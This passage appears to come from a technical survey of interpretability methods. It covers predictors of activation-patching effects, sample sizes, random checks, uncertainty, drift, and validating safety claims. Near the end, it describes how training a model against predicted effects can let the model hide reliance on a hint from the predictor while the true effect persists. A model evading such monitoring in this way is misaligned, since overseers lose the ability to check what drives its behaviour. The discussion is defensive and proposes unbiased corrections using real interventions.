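Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, provides a way to calculate how many test interventions are enough. The experimenter first states the population that the claim covers: which prompts, which interventions and how often each occurs. Each test then draws a prompt and an intervention from that population and produces a score between 0 and 1. If the number of tests is fixed in advance, the average score is within $\varepsilon$ of the true average with probability at least $1-\delta$ when

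$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

Suppose a prediction scores 1 if it is within 0.5 logits of the measured effect and 0 otherwise. Estimating the success rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence ($\varepsilon = 0.05$, $\delta = 0.05$) requires $n = \ln 40 / 0.005$, or 738 interventions after rounding up. Halving the margin to 2.5 points requires four times as many, 2,952.

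The formula counts independent draws. Patching 74 heads on each of 10 prompts gives 740 measurements, but they may tell us little about an eleventh prompt. Likewise, the evidence for a claim about new tasks depends on how many tasks the experimenter tested, and vStream's five kinds of task are a very small sample. Tomaszewski handled this well by treating each network, not each ablation, as one observation.

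The formula also fails if the experimenter keeps checking the results and stops when they look good. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, which are margins that stay valid however often someone checks. After 738 tests, the simplest kind gives a margin of about 11 points, compared with 5 from the formula. A more elaborate kind, based on betting, is much narrower when the scores vary little.

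Restoring the clean activations of a 13-head circuit in GPT-2 small recovered 97.2% of the clean behaviour on average. Showing that the true average was at least 90% took 1,875 tests with the simple method and 102 with the betting method. In repeated simulations, the betting method's margins contained the true value 93% to 100% of the time. Asiaee describes these rates as at or above the promised level, but 93% would be below it if that level was 95%, as in the rest of the paper.

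Researchers can also use the same data to compare a predictor with a baseline. Both should make predictions for the same interventions, because the difference between their errors usually varies less than the errors themselves. To look for failures, researchers can test cases where they suspect the predictor fails more often than those cases occur in the stated population, if they give them proportionally less weight in the average.

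Even a precise estimate applies only to the stated population. Asiaee compared a network that classifies handwritten digits with a compressed version of it, after swapping some hidden values between two images in both networks. When each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, the two networks agreed in 99.0% of tests. With a 50% chance, they agreed in 68.9%. More tests would have made each figure more precise but wouldn't have reduced the difference between them. Similarly, testing a patching predictor on thousands of single patches can't support a claim about joint patches.

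### Is predicting behaviour enough?

Some researchers hold that only interventions can validate an explanation. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue for this view on the grounds that a classifier can read information from a model's activations that the model may not use. They propose training models so that human-understandable concepts are part of the computation and changing a concept directly changes the output. On this view, a predictor that matches the model's behaviour but not the effects of interventions has learned correlations rather than causes.

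Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, defend the opposite position, that an internal pattern is useful if it predicts the model's behaviour on new data, whether or not it causes that behaviour. They compare this to genetics, where a correlation between red hair and painkiller tolerance can be informative without a gene-editing experiment.

Researchers trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of brackets. In the training data, valid strings had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and were correctly nested, while invalid strings failed both conditions. A model could therefore reach perfect accuracy by either counting brackets or checking the nesting. The test strings, such as "))((", had equal numbers but incorrect nesting, so each model's answers showed which rule it had learned.

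The researchers then looked for a pattern in the models' attention on ordinary strings. Some heads separated the positions where closing brackets had so far outnumbered opening ones from the rest. Of the two- and three-layer models with such a head, 96% mostly followed the nesting rule on the unseen strings. However, 32% of the models that followed the rule had no such head.

To ablate the attention patterns, the researchers replaced the attention weights with uniform ones, so every head attended equally to all earlier positions. Models with one type of nesting-related head became worse at applying the nesting rule, as expected. Models with the other type, which was far more common on ordinary strings, became better at it. The presence of this second type predicted that a model would apply the rule, even though its attention pattern interfered with doing so.

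In a second experiment, 79 models learned to turn English statements into questions. An attention pattern predicted which grammatical rule a model would use, but ablating it changed the model's accuracy on the test sentences by less than one percentage point on average.

The next table shows how well three kinds of evidence predicted the rule in bracket models not used to fit the predictor. The scores are AUROCs, where 0.5 is chance. In the last column, the test models also had a combination of depth and regularisation strength absent from the fitting data.

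| Evidence | New models | New models with new training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a nesting-related head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

A predictor that did not use the models' internals did best on familiar settings, but its performance fell almost to chance on new ones. Attention patterns lost only part of their predictive value. This supports using internals, and it shows why the harder tests matter, since results on familiar settings alone would have favored the method that generalized worse.

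In these experiments, ablation lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6 points on average, and its effects on them correlated at just 0.24 with its effects on the unusual strings. The researchers suggest that backup mechanisms compensate on familiar data and become unreliable elsewhere. If so, agreement with interventions on one set of prompts is also limited evidence about what would happen on another.

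For a predictor of patching effects, the two standards largely coincide. Its target is the result of an intervention, so success on unseen data means agreement with unseen interventions, whether its inputs are causes or correlates. The difference matters in practice when someone uses the predictions for another purpose. A score that merely correlates with failure may be good enough for flagging prompts on which a model is likely to go wrong, but it isn't good enough for choosing which head to remove. For example, disabling the heads that best predict the nesting rule might not weaken it.

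The correlational approach also needs a suitable population. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues could learn which patterns went with which rule because they had hundreds of models whose behaviour differed. Someone studying a single large language model can collect many prompts but has only one set of weights, and every correlation across those prompts depends on that model's mechanisms staying the same.

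## Deciding when to run the real intervention and when to retrain

Experimenters usually use a trained predictor to rank every candidate, then patch only the few at the top. The predictor rarely replaces real interventions altogether.

### Rank everything, patch the top

Kramár and colleagues rank components by estimated effect, then patch them in order from the largest, replacing each estimate with the measured effect. They used gradient estimates, but the procedure works with any predictor. An overestimate wastes one patch, but an underestimate goes uncorrected until the procedure reaches that component further down the list.

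Suppose a prompt has 10,000 candidate components, 50 of which have effects large enough to matter, and the experimenter can run only 100 patches. Patching 100 components at random would find an average of 0.5 important ones. The table uses invented numbers to show what a fairly good predictor might achieve.

| Components patched, from the top | Important ones found | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 28 | 56% |
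| 100 | 40 | 80% |
| 300 | 45 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 48 | 96% |
| 6,200 | 50 | 100% |

One hundred patches find eight of the ten important components with 1% of the compute of a full sweep, but finding the last two takes another 5,200 patches. Kramár and colleagues therefore compare methods by the cost of verified recall, which is the number of forward passes needed to rank the components and then patch down the ranking until all of the $K$ largest have been found. A perfect ranking would need only $K$ patches. When they required 90% of the largest components instead of all of them, they found that their improved gradient method had badly underrated only a small minority.

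The budget also limits recall. If 200 components mattered, 100 patches could find at most half of them. The experimenter in the example finds 40 important components but cannot know that there are 50 in total.

### Checks that can find a missed cause

After patching the top 100 components, the experimenter knows that 60 predictions were too high but has learned nothing about the other 9,900. If the predictor mistakenly gives a whole class of components low scores, checking only high scores will never reveal the error. Errors on top-ranked components also poorly predict errors elsewhere. In Guided-AP, a correction learned from top-ranked components made most of the other estimates worse.

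Some of the patches should therefore go to components chosen at random from the rest. These patches reveal little on a single prompt. With 10 missed components among 9,900, 20 random patches have about a 2% chance of hitting one. Even if 100 random patches find nothing, the 95% upper limit is still about 290 missed components. But if 20 random patches on each of 500 prompts find nothing, the limit falls to about three missed components per prompt on average, unless the misses are concentrated in a few prompts.

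Patching random groups tests more components in the same number of runs. If each run patches 1% of the remaining components, 2,000 runs include every component about 20 times, whereas 2,000 single patches test only a fifth of them, once each. Kramár and colleagues' estimate from such groups is unbiased if effects are additive. Under a simple model of interactions, its bias grows with the share of components patched together, which favours small groups. But at 1%, both members of a given redundant pair are patched in only one run in 10,000, so this test would probably miss the redundancy.

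Random checks can also correct the average predicted effect. Suppose the predictions average 0.030 over all components, and measured effects in a random sample are on average 0.004 higher than predicted. The corrected average is 0.034. If the predictor is good, its errors vary less than the effects, so this estimate is more precise than the average of the sampled effects alone.

In *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, Witter, Liu and Musco (2025) apply this idea to Shapley values. They fit a simple model to the outcomes of random sets, compute that model's Shapley values exactly, and correct them using the model's measured errors. With decision trees as the simple model, the error was up to 3.4 times lower than with the best earlier method. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) notes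 that the method requires a model whose own values are practical to compute. For an average patching effect, this only requires running the predictor on every component.

The correction works only if the checks were not used in training. When Witter and colleagues fitted a linear model and corrected it on the same samples, the correction to the Shapley values was exactly zero, however wrong the model was, because the fitting had already balanced the errors on those samples. They instead fit on one part of the data, correct on another, and then swap the parts. Someone running a patching predictor can do something similar by measuring its error on each new random patch before adding that patch to the training data.

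### Which predictions to distrust

Random checks estimate how often the predictor is wrong, but the experimenter also needs to know which predictions are likely to be wrong. One method is to train several predictors and see where they disagree. Schwab and Karlen trained copies of CXPlain on different resamplings of the training data, each of which left out some examples and repeated others. They used the median of the copies' scores as the estimate and the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile as a 90% interval.

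On 100 unseen images of handwritten digits, pixels with wider intervals tended to have larger errors in rank. Five copies did better than random uncertainty scores, and 100 did better still. The test didn't measure whether the intervals contained the true value 90% of the time.

For choosing what to patch, it is enough that wider intervals go with larger errors. Suppose effects above 0.5 matter, and the predictor gives one component an effect of 0.1 with an interval from −0.1 to 0.9. Ranking components by predicted effect would probably leave this one unchecked, while ranking them by the upper end of the interval would put it near the top.

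All the copies can learn from the same labels, so an ensemble needs no extra interventions. In the earlier break-even example, labeling took 200,000 passes and fitting took 100,000. Fitting five copies would raise the total from 300,000 passes to 700,000 and the break-even point from about 300 prompts to about 700.

Copies that read the same inputs also miss the same information. In the earlier example of two redundant heads, a predictor that reads only head A learns to output 0.2 on every prompt, although the true effect is always 0 or 1. Every copy would learn roughly the same number, so the interval would be narrow even though every prediction was wrong. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) argues that methods for selecting important neurons can likewise give perfectly stable rankings that are wrong.

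A more direct approach is to predict the error. Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon (2024), in *Selective Explanations*, trained a second network to estimate the squared difference between a predictor's Shapley values and values computed by sampling. They also tried an ensemble of 20 predictors with different random seeds. In both cases, the user chooses what share of inputs gets the predictor's answer, and the method runs the model more times on the inputs with the highest estimated error.

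The next table gives the mean squared error over all inputs and over the half that the method trusted most.

| Task | All inputs | Most trusted half |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting income from personal data | 0.014 | 0.003 |
| Predicting how widely people share an article | 0.032 | 0.025 |
| Classifying reviews as positive or negative | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Detecting toxic text | 0.032 | 0.007 |

The reduction in error ranges from about a fifth for news articles to nearly four fifths for income and toxic text. On the two text tasks, the second network chose almost as well as an oracle with access to the true errors.

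For the distrusted inputs, Monteiro Paes and colleagues blend the prediction with a new sampled estimate instead of discarding it:

$$\text{blend} = \lambda \times \text{prediction} + (1-\lambda) \times \text{sampled estimate}.$$

They fit $\lambda$ separately for groups of inputs with similar estimated error. Suppose the squared error is 4 for the prediction and 12 for the sampled estimate, and the two errors are unrelated. The best $\lambda$ is then 12/16, or 0.75, and the blend's error is $0.75^2 \times 4 + 0.25^2 \times 12 = 3$, lower than either alone. In the experiments, the sampled estimates were worse than the predictions on two of the four datasets. On those two, replacing predictions with sampled estimates increased the error, while blending them reduced it.

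Blending the network's prediction with a new measurement helps only when the measurement is noisy. A patch from one fixed prompt gives an exact result, so the experimenter should use that result alone.

Noise also affects the second network, because it learns from differences between predictions and sampled estimates. On average, its target is the predictor's squared error plus the sampling variance. An input with a squared error of 1 and a variance of 9 scores 10, while one with a squared error of 4 and a variance of 2 scores 6, so the extra runs go first to the input with the smaller error. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also fitted this network on the predictor's own training data, where errors tend to be unusually small, so fitting it on held-out patches would be safer.

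A later method learns to withhold bad explanations. In *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier, REX, to separate good explanations from bad ones on five tabular datasets. Its AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.99 (0.5 is chance). On a sleep dataset, REX scored 0.77, while the confidence of the model being explained scored 0.24, so explanations tended to be worse where that model was more confident. A model's confidence in its answer can therefore be a poor guide to the quality of the explanation.

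However, REX had an advantage because its inputs included measurements of faithfulness and stability, and an explanation counted as good if it was faithful, stable and plausible. Measuring faithfulness takes extra runs of the studied model, which a patching predictor is supposed to avoid. The explanations also came from KernelSHAP, so the results don't show how well REX would detect errors in a trained predictor.

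### When a predictor goes out of date

Changes in the prompts are the best-documented reason that predictors get worse. vStream lost accuracy on unfamiliar tasks, and its fidelity also fell about a fifth of the way into reasoning that ended in a wrong answer. An overall average can hide such failures. Flaxman and colleagues trained FADO, a predictor for tabular data, on eleven families of simulated systems, and the correlation between predicted and true effects ranged from 0.74 to 0.99 across those families. Recording errors separately for each type of prompt helps show where a predictor has stopped working.

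Fine-tuning the studied model can also make a predictor obsolete, though the evidence is indirect. Llama-3-8B could describe directions in Llama-3.1-8B almost as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself, which suggests that activations can keep their meaning through further training. Their effects may still change. If fine-tuning alters only the layers after a head, the head's activation on a given prompt stays the same, and so does the output of a predictor that reads only that activation. Monitoring the predictor's inputs would therefore miss a change in the patching effect, and detecting it would require new patches.

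The experimenter can test the predictor regularly by running a small random set of real patches. Suppose 5% of predictions missed by more than the permitted margin when the predictor was new, and the experimenter wants to detect a rise to 15%. With 100 independent checks, an alarm set at 10 or more misses would detect that rise about 94% of the time and go off falsely about 3% of the time. A weekly test would produce one or two false alarms a year.

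If the alarm goes off and the predictions are all too low by a similar amount or factor, a new constant may be enough to correct them. If the errors vary with the prompt, the predictor has to be trained on new labels. Full retraining in the break-even example takes 300,000 passes, so it saves compute only if the experimenter will analyse more than about 300 prompts before the model next changes. Updating the old predictor with 100 patches on each of 200 prompts, plus a tenth of the original fitting, would take 30,000 passes and start to save compute after about 30 prompts. If the model changes every 200 prompts, only the update saves compute, provided that it restores the accuracy.

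Using the scores to train the studied model creates a harder problem, because training can lower the predicted effect without lowering the true one. Suppose developers penalise a model for the predicted effect of removing a hint, so that it stops relying on hints. The predictor bases its score on how strongly certain heads attend to the hint. Training can lower that attention while other heads, which the predictor gives little weight, start carrying the same information. The predicted effect might then fall from 6 to 1 while the true effect stays at 6.

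Kang and colleagues cite Pruthi and colleagues (2020), who showed that one can manipulate attention weights without changing a model's predictions. So this kind of evasion is possible, but the result doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce it. Retraining the predictor would help only until the model adapted again.

Developers could reduce the incentive by mixing real interventions into the penalty. They would measure the true effect in a random fraction $q$ of cases and, in those cases, use

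$$\text{prediction} + \frac{\text{measured effect} - \text{prediction}}{q}.$$

Suppose $q$ is 10%, the predicted effect is 1 and the true effect is 6. The penalty is then 1 in 90% of cases and 51 in the other 10%. It averages 6, the true effect, so exploiting the predictor's errors no longer lowers the expected penalty. However, the training signal becomes much noisier, and the noise grows as the predictor gets worse.

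### How much checking each use needs

Exploration needs the fewest checks. A researcher looking for components to study wastes only one patch on each false lead, and can patch the promising components before building a theory on them. The main danger is missing an unexpected mechanism, so it is still worth patching a few components at random.

Real interventions are too slow for a live display. Kang and colleagues estimate that people silently read about 6 tokens a second. On Qwen3-VL, vStream is much faster than that, while the gradient, relevance and activation methods in their comparison are slower than reading speed. After the model finishes, a background process can ablate the highlighted regions and mark any that turn out not to matter.

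vStream estimates one effect for each image region, then spreads it over the region's patches using the attention map of DINOv3, the separate vision model that defines the regions. The brightest spot a viewer sees within a region therefore shows where DINOv3 attends, which may be unrelated to what the studied model used.

Mistakes matter more in context pruning, because removing a necessary passage can change the answer. AT2's pruning improved answers on average, but it can still make individual answers worse. Running the model once more without the removed passages shows how much less likely the original answer becomes in each case. If the probability falls a lot, the case needs review, although the new answer isn't necessarily worse.

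A safety claim has to be tested with the real intervention. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, calls causal interventions the gold standard for finding the components responsible for a behaviour, despite the computation they require. If a developer claims that disabling five heads stops a model from giving dangerous instructions, the test is to disable all five together on varied prompts and measure both the dangerous behaviour and any loss of ordinary ability. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, for example, intervening on selected rows of Llama-3.1-8B's weights raised its refusal rate on hate and crime prompts to between 82% and 95%, while the model refused at most 8% of harmless requests.

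A claim that nothing else in the model can produce the behaviour is much harder to support. Patching the predictor's top choices provides almost no evidence for it, and random patches can only put an upper limit on how many other causes remain. Backup components may start to matter only after the five heads are disabled, so the experimenter has to repeat the random and group patches in that condition.
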